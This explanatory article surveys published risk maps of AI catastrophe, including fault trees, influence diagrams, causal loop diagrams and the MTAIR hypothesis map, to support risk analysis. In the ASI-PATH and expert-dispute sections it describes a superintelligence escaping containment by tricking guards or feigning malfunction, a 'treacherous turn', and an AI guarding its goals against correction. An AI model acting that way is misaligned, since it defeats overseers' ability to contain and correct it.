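# Published causal and concept maps of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe or human disempowerment

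## What a map of AI risk shows and how to read one

A map of AI risk is a diagram of boxes and lines that shows how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to a catastrophe. Researchers have published such maps since 2016. Some, such as the 2016 ASI-PATH model, use fault trees, a method borrowed from nuclear and aerospace engineering. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project mapped the hypotheses on which experts disagree. More recent diagrams trace feedback loops, in which a race between companies or a loss of human influence speeds itself up. A box, or node, stands for an event, a hypothesis or a quantity. The meaning of a line depends on the kind of map, so a reader has to know the kind to interpret the diagram correctly.

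People draw these maps because the arguments are long. An author may spend one chapter on why machines will overtake human researchers and another on why the machines' goals will go astray, and by the end the reader has accepted a dozen premises, several without noticing. Two authors can agree on the conclusion for incompatible reasons, or disagree because of one assumption that neither spelled out. When each premise has its own box, a critic can point to the one they reject. Researchers call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's conclusion in the wider dispute. Barrett and Baum (2016), who introduced the ASI-PATH model in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, concede that it is wrong, as all models are, but say it can also help analysts see where the main uncertainties lie, which early events to watch for, and where somebody could step in.

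### The vocabulary

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The MTAIR team uses a related concept, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI at a broadly human level or better, and treats it as the precursor of transformative AI.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Catastrophic risk" is a broader term. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries. It counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as catastrophic. It uses "misalignment" to mean that an AI system departs from what its developers or operators want because of the goals it pursues.

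A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead large enough for one actor or coalition to dominate the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in Barrett and Baum's model the actor is the AI itself. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, can happen without anyone gaining a DSA or seizing power.

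Koessler and Schuett also separate misuse, where people intend the harm, from accidents, where they do not, and from structural risks, which arise from economic and political forces acting together. They name competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety as one important source of structural risk. All three types of diagram can show a simple example of this: a rival makes progress, and a laboratory cuts its testing to keep up, then releases an unsafe system. The probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

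### Fault trees: a line as a logical requirement

An analyst builds a fault tree backwards from one final failure, called the top event. The analyst places the events and conditions that could produce it below it, then the causes of those, down to basic events that are not split further. The top event needs a criterion so that people can agree on whether it has happened. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of a cooling system that needs two of its three pumps to run for 12 hours. Failure means two pumps do not start, or stop too early.

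Small symbols called gates show how the lower events combine. Under an AND gate, the upper event occurs only if all the lower ones do. In NASA's example, a circuit loses power only if both fuel cells and the battery fail. Under an OR gate, one lower event is enough. For example, a valve may be stuck closed because of a hardware failure, a test or a human error, each of which is a more specific description of the closed valve. A reader can therefore check a tree by seeing whether the inputs to each OR gate restate the event above them and the inputs to each AND gate jointly cause it.

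The laboratory's story, as a fault tree, looks like this:

- The laboratory releases a system with a dangerous fault (AND)
  - Training leaves a dangerous fault in the system: 20%
  - Testing does not catch the fault (OR)
    - The laboratory cuts the test short (AND)
      - A rival makes major progress: 50%
      - The laboratory cuts the test, given the rival's progress: 60%
    - The fault would slip past even a full test: 10%

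Suppose that a shortened test catches nothing. When events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, the rules are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The second rule calculates the chance that neither event happens and subtracts it from 1. Each additional input adds a factor to both rules.

The calculation starts at the bottom. The chance of a shortened test is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Testing therefore misses a fault with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37%, and the top event has a probability of 0.2 × 0.37, or 7.4%. Engineers often skip the subtraction and add the inputs of an OR gate, which is nearly right when the probabilities are small. NASA notes that most failure probabilities are below 10%, but estimates about AI can be far higher. Adding inputs of 60% and 50% would give an impossible 110%, while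 the exact rule gives 80%.

Even without numbers, the tree shows which combinations of events are sufficient for disaster. Engineers call the smallest such combinations minimal cut sets, and this tree has two. In one, training leaves a fault, a rival advances and the laboratory cuts its test. In the other, training leaves a fault that a full test would miss. Ending the race would block only the first route, leaving a 2% risk, whereas fault-free training would block both. Barrett and Baum point out that the gates matter a great deal for safety planning, because one good safeguard is enough if catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, but all of them have to hold if any single lapse is sufficient.

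The weak point is the assumption that inputs are independent. The laboratory's decision to cut its test depends on the rival, which is why that box contains the word "given". NASA prescribes this wording for dependent inputs, and the number in the box is then a conditional probability. Dependence between distant branches is easier to overlook. For example, a rival's progress might also cause the laboratory to rush training, making faults more common in the same situations where the test is cut. An analyst could rewrite the tree to account for this dependence, which the drawing above does not show.

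### Influence diagrams: a line as a flow of evidence

In an influence diagram, an arrow from A to B means that knowing A changes the probability of B. Barrett and Baum describe the method as a Bayesian network, a web of conditional probabilities, with added decision nodes whose values somebody chooses. But Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Networks*, list "influence diagram" as one of several names for the plain network, and some authors also use the term for causal loop diagrams, so it helps to check a map's own key.

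The laboratory's story now needs four nodes: the rival's progress, the fault, the length of the test, and the release of an unsafe system. Arrows run from the rival's progress to both the fault and the test, and from those two to the release. Behind each node sits a table of conditional probabilities. Two of the tables, combined, might read:

| Rival makes major progress? | Chance that training leaves a fault | Chance that the laboratory cuts the test |
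|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 60% |
| No | 10% | 0% |

Averaged over both rows, faults still have a probability of 20% and shortened tests 30%, as in the tree. The risk of an unsafe release, however, is more than a third higher. It is 0.3 × 0.64, or 19.2%, if the rival advances and 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, if not. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall risk is 10.1%. The arrow from the rival's progress to the fault accounts for the whole increase.

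Observing an effect also changes the probability of its causes, even though the arrows run from cause to effect. Someone who learns only that the laboratory has released an unsafe system should raise their probability that a rival had advanced, from 50% to about 95%. If the analyst turns the length of the test into a decision node and sets it to "full", the risk falls to 2%. If an observer instead sees the laboratory choose to run a full test, their estimate of the risk falls further, to about 1.6%. The choice suggests that no rival was pressing and that training was less hurried, which a test required by a rule would not.

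An arrow in an influence diagram need not be causal. If a laboratory stops advertising for testers, an outsider may reasonably infer that a rival has pulled ahead, and may draw an arrow from the advertisements to the rival's progress, even though the advertisements did not cause it. The arrow is useful for estimating a probability, but it doesn't show what would happen if a regulator made the laboratory place more advertisements.

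The tables grow quickly as parents are added. A node with three parents, each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 27 combinations, and Barbrook-Johnson and Penn report that maps built with experts rarely allow more than two or three parents per node. But they see an advantage in the tables over simple on-off logic, because a 10% chance of failure when every listed safeguard is in place can account for everything the mapmaker left out.

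These diagrams are also normally acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads back to its starting node. The computer works out each node from its parents, so in a closed loop it would have no node to start from. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn consider this a real drawback, since feedback often drives complex systems. The usual remedy is to draw the same quantity several times, with one node for the rival's progress this year and another for next year. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn call this awkward, and incomplete if the map covers only a turn or two of the loop. Analytica, the software behind the MTAIR map, does accept loops if each one includes a time lag, according to *Simple influence diagram*, a page from its maker, Lumina.

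### Causal loop diagrams: a line as a cause with a sign

So far only the laboratory has responded to its rival, but in a race the rival also responds to the laboratory. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risk because technical, economic and political factors interact, and they recommend adding causal maps that show those interactions.

In a causal loop diagram the nodes are quantities that can rise and fall, and the arrows may form closed loops. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities move in the same direction, other things being equal. A minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. The race then runs as follows:

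rival's progress → (+) pressure on the laboratory → (−) testing time → (−) speed of the laboratory's releases → (+) pressure on the rival → (+) rival's progress

A loop with an even number of minus signs (including zero) is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change, while one with an odd number is a balancing loop, which counteracts it. The loop here has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Counting is quick, but Sterman (2001) warns in *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* that people mislabel links and miscount signs, and he prefers to trace a small change all the way round the loop. Here, if the rival speeds up, pressure on the laboratory rises, testing time shrinks and releases come faster, which puts more pressure on the rival, and it speeds up again.

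Another loop may pull the other way:

testing time → (−) unsafe releases → (+) accidents → (+) public demand for testing → (+) testing time

The loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing. Sterman advises mapmakers to draw the goal of a balancing loop explicitly. Here the goal is the number of accidents the public will tolerate, and giving it its own box lets people argue about who sets it.

Sterman's other rules are stricter than those for influence diagrams. Every arrow must represent a cause. Ice-cream sales and murders rise together because hot weather raises both, so a causal loop diagram must not have an arrow from one to the other, although an influence diagram could, because one is evidence of the other. If it is unclear whether an arrow should be marked plus or minus, it probably combines two pathways that need separate arrows. For example, a rival's progress might shorten the laboratory's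 tests through competitive pressure, but also lengthen them if the rival's new system has alarming faults that make everyone more careful.

An analyst can use this diagram to explain why testing might keep shrinking after the original scare has passed, and where someone might break the cycle. The diagram doesn't give the probability that the laboratory releases an unsafe system, and the signs alone don't show which loop will dominate. The balancing loop may act too late because accidents happen only after release, but how late depends on quantities the diagram doesn't include.

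Stock-and-flow models supply the quantities. A stock is something that accumulates or drains, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, held that all systems consist only of stocks and flows. Suppose the stock is the unrepaired faults in the laboratory's released systems, and there are 20 of them. If four new faults arrive each month and engineers repair a fifth of the stock, the stock stays at 20. If the laboratory then cuts its testing and eight arrive each month, the stock rises to 24, then to 27.2, and gradually approaches 40, where repairs again match arrivals. A full model would also make the number of arrivals depend on testing time, and testing time on the rival. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn warn that such simulations can look more convincing than they should, since the results may depend on parameters that few readers inspect. The repair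 rate is one such parameter in this example, and halving it would make the stock approach 80 instead of 40.

It helps to ask three questions about any map of AI risk. The first is what it clarified, such as a premise or dependence that had gone unnoticed in prose. The second is what it omitted, as the laboratory's fault tree omits the rival's reply. The third is what it got wrong, which could be a gate, a sign, a probability or an expectation that later events have contradicted.

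## Fault trees and event sequences that end in catastrophe

The top event in the ASI-PATH fault tree is an artificial superintelligence (an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects) gaining control of the world and then causing a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum built the tree from the literature of the time, relying heavily on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and did not assign probabilities to its boxes.

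The scenario in ASI-PATH starts with a seed AI, a system that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI produces a more intelligent successor, which then produces another. Researchers call this chain takeoff. The scenario ends with a superintelligence that holds a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and uses it disastrously.

### ASI-PATH from the top event down

The top three layers are as follows. The labels P1 to P6 come from a later paper that gave numerical estimates for the six bottom conditions.

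- A superintelligence causes a global catastrophe (AND)
  - An AI takes off and gains a decisive strategic advantage (AND)
    - P1: Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
    - P2: People create a seed AI
    - P3: Containment fails
  - The superintelligence acts unsafely (AND)
    - P4: Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
    - P5: The AI does not make its own goals safe
    - P6: Nothing deters it from acting unsafely

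Every gate is an AND gate, so a catastrophe requires all six conditions.

Several of the boxes correspond to older debates. Some researchers doubt that humans could ever build an AI as intelligent as themselves, let alone one that could design AIs more intelligent than itself (P1). Others have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become altruistic on its own, which would make P5 small. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even the goal of playing chess well could be dangerous, because a machine relentlessly pursuing it might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom holds that nobody could deter an AI that already dominates the world, which would put P6 close to 1.

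Three of the boxes have their own trees. P2 can happen by any of several routes. Developers might write an AI with human-level general intelligence, or one might emerge from a network of lesser AIs. They might build a specialist AI that is worse than people at most things but good at coding and AI research. They might copy part of the brain's design, perhaps capturing how people think but not what motivates them, which could make safe goals harder to achieve. Or they might emulate a whole brain, which requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. Boxes marked "other" cover any routes that Barrett and Baum had not thought of.

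They also attached decision nodes from influence diagrams to the tree. One of these, "review boards", represents a decision to vet risky projects. It has a separate arrow to each route because the boards might influence some routes more than others. Reviewers could probably find a large brain-modelling project more easily than an AI that emerged from the internet's existing infrastructure.

Containment (P3) covers anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Takeoff limits stop the AI from improving itself into a superintelligence. They can fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for anyone to intervene, or in a soft one, which is slow enough for people to respond. Either kind may come from more hardware, faster hardware or smarter software. Superintelligence containment restrains an AI that is already superintelligent. It fails if the developers never put it in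 place, or if the AI escapes, for example by tricking its guards or pretending to malfunction.

Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how these two kinds of containment combine. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" superintelligence containment fails, but in the next sentence they require both failures. Only the second version makes sense, because with an OR gate, containment would count as having failed even when a superintelligence was securely contained.

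The largest subtree belongs to P4, the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. It starts from three lines of safety work. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof, before launch, that the safety measures were correct. Others preferred to shape the AI's goals with reward and punishment as it grew, somewhat as parents raise a child, which requires a soft takeoff. The third line is a catch-all. Each line can fail in any of five ways:

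- Nobody attempts it.
- The theory is wrong, so that the chosen goal turns out to be dangerous.
- The implementation is wrong, perhaps because of a coding error.
- An adversary interferes, such as a rogue employee, a competing team or a misguided government.
- Something else goes wrong.

Each of these failures can occur before or during takeoff, which makes 30 bottom nodes (3 × 5 × 2). Barrett and Baum avoid drawing them all by using modules, each of which stands for a repeated part of the tree. Module X contains the five types of failure, and each type has a module Y under it with the two phases. A decision to encourage safety research can affect each of the 30 nodes differently. For example, it might easily persuade developers to attempt a proof before launch, but there may be no time to develop a better theory once takeoff has begun.

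The modules keep the diagram compact, but it is hard to see how anyone would fill in all 30 boxes. Fourteen of them use the word "other" at least once, as in "another type of attempt fails for another reason during takeoff".

### The "AND/OR?" gates

Barrett and Baum drew the P4 subtree a second time, arranged by safety measure. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI before launch: goals that will be safe once it is a superintelligence, goals that stay the same as it improves itself, openness to training during takeoff, and any other measure. They could also take measures during takeoff. It was unclear from the literature how many of these measures are needed for safety, so Barrett and Baum labeled two gates "AND/OR?".

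The upper gate joins the measures taken before launch to those taken during takeoff. It is an AND gate if either group of measures would be enough to make the AI's goals safe, because human attempts then fail only when both groups fail. If safety needs both groups, the failure of either is enough, so the gate is an OR. For instance, trainers can't correct an AI during takeoff if its designers didn't make it open to training.

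The lower gate, which covers the four measures before launch, has the same problem. Safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable, and this suggests an OR gate. But an AI that accepts correction may not need safe or stable goals at the start, which suggests an AND gate.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each of the four measures before launch has a 50% chance of failing, that measures during takeoff also have a 50% chance, and that all the failures are independent. The probability that human attempts fail is then:

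| | Lower gate is AND | Lower gate is OR |
|---|---|---|
| Upper gate is AND | 3% | 47% |
| Upper gate is OR | 53% | 97% |

Better estimates of how often each measure fails would not close that gap. Barrett and Baum suggest running every combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each, and they say a key uncertainty is which combination of measures safety requires. Weighting the four cells equally gives 50%, which readers could easily mistake for an ordinary coin-flip estimate if they saw it without the table.

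Safety might require any two of the four measures, just as NASA's cooling system needs two of its three pumps, but neither an AND gate nor an OR gate alone can express this. The two drawings also differ. In module Y, the first joins failure before takeoff and failure during takeoff with an OR gate, so either is sufficient, while the second leaves open how they combine.

### Numbers for a dispute between two experts

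*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the six conditions to model a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Both are concerned about superintelligence, but they differ on three points, each of which bears on one box in the fault tree.

On containment (P3), Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to give itself away long before that, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. Baum and colleagues named this view the "sordid stumble". If people can spot bad values early, they have a better chance of containing the AI.

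P4 concerns human attempts to make an AI's goals safe. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. Goertzel considers a milder thesis, that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but that AI systems are getting better at learning hard things.

Bostrom and Goertzel both address whether the AI makes its own goals safe (P5). Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, since a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel proposes that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, but concedes that those values might be abstract enough to include value systems that people would find abhorrent.

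The model multiplies the six probabilities, as Joe Carlsmith's later estimate for power-seeking AI also does:

P = P1 × P2 × P3 × P4 × P5 × P6

For each disputed condition, the probability is a weighted average of the two men's positions, where B stands for Bostrom, G for Goertzel and W for the weight on each:

Pn = WnB × PnB + WnG × PnG

The two weights add up to 1. Baum and colleagues set P1, P2 and P6 to 1 for convenience, because the dispute did not concern them. They then chose a number to represent each man's position, and set the weights according to how plausible they themselves found the arguments:

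| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P4: human attempts fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P5: AI does not make its goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives about a 25% chance of catastrophe. Equal weights give 26%, Bostrom's positions alone give 51%, and Goertzel's alone give 10%.

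Baum and colleagues call these values illustrative and say they estimated them with little effort. Some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Both experts could be mistaken, and other plausible positions could put the probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Baum and colleagues also think 25% is probably too high, partly because it is not certain that anyone will create a seed AI. If P2 were 0.5, every result would halve.

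The breakdown is more useful than the total. Bostrom's figure is about five times Goertzel's, the product of three ratios: 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for human attempts and 1.9 for the AI's own goals. The dispute over treachery, which affects containment, contributes least, partly because Baum and colleagues reasoned that detecting bad values is only one part of containment and so allowed a difference of just ten percentage points. Someone who thinks deception decides whether containment works would choose a larger difference.

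The formula also treats the three disputes as independent, so evidence that Bostrom is right about one does not make him more likely to be right about the others. If instead one of the two men is right about all three, and each is equally likely to be that one, the risk is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%, compared with 26% when each box is averaged separately.

Goertzel's idea that superintelligent minds might converge on universal values fits the tree badly. Baum and colleagues point out that such convergence could lead an AI that started with good values to drift away from them. The AND gate does not include this path to disaster, unless the drift counts as a failure of the human attempt. Baum and colleagues also apply the model to confinement, which may make an AI easier to contain but harder to teach human values.

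### What ASI-PATH leaves out

Barrett and Baum restricted the tree to takeover by a self-improving AI because that scenario had attracted much scholarly and popular attention. The tree therefore omits other scenarios, such as someone using an AI to make a biological weapon, or a large number of ordinary AI systems doing harm together. Even a well-founded estimate of the top event's probability would cover only part of the risk from AI.

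They also assumed, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not inherently catastrophic. If a superintelligence ruled the world forever, kept everyone healthy and ignored what they wanted, the top event would not have occurred, although many people would call this an existential catastrophe.

A reader who would count that outcome can drop the right-hand half of the tree, leaving P1 × P2 × P3. With Baum and colleagues' weighted values, this raises the result from 25% to 51%. It also brings the two experts much closer, at 60% for Bostrom and 50% for Goertzel. In this model they disagree mainly about what a dominant AI would do, and much less about whether an AI would become dominant. The moral assumption at the top of the tree therefore matters about as much as any technical dispute below it.

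ASI-PATH also has no node for competition between developers, though Barrett and Baum mention a race as a possible reason to launch a seed AI early and a competing team as one example of an adversary. In the earlier example of the laboratory and its rival, the same cause hurried the training and shortened the test. ASI-PATH has separate boxes for a missing attempt at safety and a faulty implementation, but nothing in the tree makes both more likely when a rival pulls ahead. Barrett and Baum called the model version 1.0 and expected to change it, so the omission is a limit of this tree more than of fault trees in general.

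### Starting from the system instead of the disaster

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies methods that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft to general-purpose AI. Assessors go through the characteristics of a particular AI system and look for many separate routes to harm, instead of working down from one top event. The characteristics fall into four groups: capabilities, specialist knowledge, "affordances" such as internet access, and the parts of society that the system might affect.

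An assessment repeats the same steps for each characteristic:

1. The assessors imagine that this characteristic reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible.
2. They write a scenario as a chain of causes, working forwards from the AI system, backwards from the harm, or both.
3. They grade the harm from 1 (marginal but not trivial) to 6 (a global catastrophe).
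4. They place the scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, which run from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds longer than one to a trillion.
5. A spreadsheet converts each pair of grades into a risk level from 0 to 9 and reports the highest level for each group of characteristics.

To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors break it into conditional steps, such as whether a capability exists, whether someone then misuses it, and whether that misuse causes harm. Results from other tests can inform the estimate for a single step. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely a criminal is to get past it.

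One of Wisakanto and colleagues' pathways begins with an AI system that helps diagnose patients and is biased against a particular group. Each error may do little harm, but the errors accumulate as the system sees more patients. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same group is harmed at many of them. Doctors then adapt their practice to rely on the systems. The pathway ends in damage to public health among vulnerable people. Wisakanto and colleagues call the mechanisms that carry harm from one step to the next "propagation operators", and they list them to remind assessors to look beyond the first technical fault.

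ASI-PATH could not represent this pathway, because the pathway involves no AI that seeks power or improves itself. However, the pathway also ends far short of extinction. The framework puts extinction and less severe outcomes on one scale, which makes it broader than ASI-PATH but less detailed about any single route. Its authors accept the loss of detail because they prefer a mediocre answer to the right question over an excellent answer to the wrong one.

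Reporting the highest risk level stops assessors from diluting one severe scenario by averaging it with mild ones, but it doesn't show how moderate risks add up. Ten independent scenarios, each with a 10% chance of disaster, have a 65% chance of producing at least one, while the highest single figure is still 10%. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice many moderate risks there.

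Wisakanto and colleagues say that the estimates depend on subjective judgement and that other assessors may not reproduce them exactly. There is little evidence against which to check estimates for events that have never happened. The supplied examples may anchor assessors and keep them from imagining more unusual risks. A thorough assessment takes considerable time and expertise, and outsiders may lack access to the system's design. They also want better ways to model correlated failures across several AI systems, because most current methods examine one system at a time.

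### Six risks and a gradual ending

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin first describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing, whether one agent or many take part, and whether the causes form a linear chain or feed back on one another. Chin then names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and finally draws a flowchart from one scenario and looks for places to intervene.

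Chin uses "gradual loss of control" for something close to gradual disempowerment. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, which many people would welcome. As companies and others use it widely, people lose the jobs that support them, can no longer afford what they need to survive, and lose their autonomy. Because the same capabilities create both the hazard and the benefit, Chin sees little room to act at the start of the pathway. Most of the measures come later and involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

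Chin labels this risk non-linear and attributes it to many interacting agents, which doesn't fit the pathway very well. The pathway is a single sequence from capability to poverty, with no link from people's lost income back to their political influence, or from one company's automation to its competitors'. The labels are also inconsistent, since the detailed profile leaves open whether the harm comes from the AI's success or failure, while the summary table attributes it to success.

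Chin's historical parallel is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion from US share values within half an hour. The crash is a good example of a sudden failure after a slow build-up, because automated trading had spread over years. It is a weaker guide to permanent loss, because prices rebounded within the same half-hour.

Competition does appear in the geopolitical pathway, where a race to develop AI raises tension between countries and ends in war. In this pathway, the race causes harm by damaging diplomatic relations, not by shortening safety tests.

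Chin acknowledges that the list of six risks is incomplete, that other dimensions might be as useful, and that each flowchart shows only one scenario. The work assigns no probabilities or severities. The risks may also combine, for example if an AI race leads an authoritarian government to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on autonomous weapons.

### What makes a catastrophe permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concentrates on the steps between severe harm, such as economic collapse, and existential catastrophe. It distinguishes three endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilization from which survivors can never recover, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence.

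The main sequence starts with a dangerous process involving AI, such as a misaligned system or deliberate misuse. Its effects reach the real world and spread, and people fail to stop them. A civilization-scale catastrophe follows. Survivors then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and the loss becomes permanent. The steps may overlap, and a pathway can begin at a later step.

Each step in a sequence needs its own evidence. Evidence that an AI could disable power grids, for example, would not show that survivors could never restore them. Extinction is especially hard to establish because people live in many places and some depend less than others on modern infrastructure, so anyone arguing that a sequence ends in extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors.

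In a separate sequence, humans lose influence without a disaster. People and institutions hand important decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or efficient. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. Humans may keep their formal authority but lose the practical ability to use it. If they also lose every realistic way to regain that ability, the disempowerment is permanent, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

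Sienicki and Sienicki express the two routes as a sum. In words, the probability of an existential outcome is:

P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without such a catastrophe)

To use invented numbers, if a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 20% chance of then leading to permanent loss, it adds 2% to the total probability of permanent loss. If permanent loss without a catastrophe has a probability of 3%, the total is 5%, and most of it comes from cases without a catastrophe. The authors point out that an analyst may omit these cases only by explicitly assuming that their probability is zero. Any fault tree whose top event is a sudden disaster omits them.

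Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual. They say that they do not carry out a "failure modes and effects analysis", a standard procedure in which engineers score how often each fault occurs and how easily they can detect it, and they estimate no probability of extinction. Many of their scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise. Their demand for proof of permanence is also hard to meet in practice. They note that a society's failure to recover by a given date would not prove that it never could, so decision-makers would have to act before the question was settled.

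### Correlated failures and disputed structure

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed what AI risk models cannot yet do. The workshop concentrated on AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction and covered only some kinds of loss of control, so its conclusions come mostly from the areas with the best data. The problems are likely to be worse when modeling a takeover like the one in ASI-PATH.

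Two of the reviewed methods illustrate the current state of the field. One breaks a cyberattack into steps, uses expert estimates of how much an AI's benchmark scores should raise the chance of success at each step, and simulates the total damage. The other uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether a threat has crossed a level that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment.

Correlation is a problem for both the older fault trees and the newer event sequences. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so an attacker who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next.

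Correlations between conditions can greatly change their combined probability. If each of ASI-PATH's six conditions had a probability of 60% and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 5%. If one hidden factor made them all hold or fail together, it would be 60%. Conditional probabilities solve this problem in principle, but someone has to estimate them. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling these links can introduce new numbers too uncertain for the modelling to be useful.

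More detail can therefore make a model worse. Several participants doubted that the available evidence justified complicated trees, whose results may look precise but change greatly with poorly supported assumptions. Simple models, however, leave scenarios out. The workshop concluded that many current estimates may be only lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help to compare safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound.

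Most of these models also show one attack against one fixed set of defences, although attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within hours. Modellers could add time steps or feedback, but they would then have still more inputs to estimate.

The results also cannot be checked against past events, as actuaries check a flood model against past floods, because the catastrophes in these models have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. In an "uplift study", for instance, researchers measure how much better novices perform a hacking task with an AI's help, and the result can test one step of a longer sequence. Where no such data exist, modellers rely on experts, but few people know both AI and the relevant threat. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of experts, which risks circularity because the estimates then come from the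 same kind of system whose danger is in question.

Specialists also have not agreed on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or some other kind of model suits a given risk, and results from different kinds are hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models side by side. Weather and epidemic forecasters combine models in this way and give more weight to those that predict better, but that weighting is harder to apply to catastrophes with no record of successful predictions.

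Jackson and colleagues add that models with different totals may still be useful if they rank the possible safeguards in the same order. An "AND/OR?" gate can change the ranking as well as the total, so two analysts who agree on every probability but disagree about the gate may spend money on different safeguards. Suppose one safeguard has a 10% chance of failing and a second has a 60% chance, the failures are independent, and there is enough money to cut one of these figures by ten percentage points. If catastrophe requires both failures, the risk is 6%. Improving the first safeguard removes that risk, while improving the second only lowers it to 5%. If either failure is enough, the risk is 64%. Improving the first safeguard then lowers it to 60%, while improving the second lowers it to 55%.

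## The MTAIR map and the diagram of disagreements behind it

ASI-PATH has two gates marked "AND/OR?", but the diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) consists largely of unsettled questions. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends, or at least to try. Cottier and Shah collected the hypotheses that lead people to favour one argument about AI risk over another, and linked each hypothesis to the scenarios and research plans it supports, rather than working down from a disaster. The MTAIR project later built on the diagram to make a much larger software model.

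### Fifteen disputed questions

The post discusses 15 hypotheses, each phrased as a question. Other boxes in the diagram describe scenarios, such as a superintelligence that pursues its own goals and resists correction, or research approaches, such as learning from mistakes along the way.

Cottier and Shah included only ideas in their diagram that were closely connected to AI systems that work against people while pursuing an objective, and that someone had explained well enough for the two of them to find plausible. They left out premises that few safety researchers dispute, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

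Arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" lead out of the hypotheses, some with a short reason written beside them. The arrows represent flows of evidence or loose associations, so answering "Yes" does not logically commit anyone to the next box. Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow an arrow blindly, because a reader may disagree with the reason beside it.

A reader might begin at the box "Agentive AGI?", which concerns whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent with open-ended goals. AGI here means a system that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant cognitive task. The main alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler in which many specialised systems together reach superhuman ability without forming one agent.

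Nearby boxes contain questions that bear on the answer. One is whether agents have some advantage, such as greater efficiency, that would make people want to build them. Another is whether separate modules outperform one integrated system that uses the same resources. People specialise in their jobs, which is evidence for modules, but neural networks that learn a whole task from start to finish have done well, which is evidence for integration. A third question is whether an agent might develop by accident inside something that people built for another purpose.

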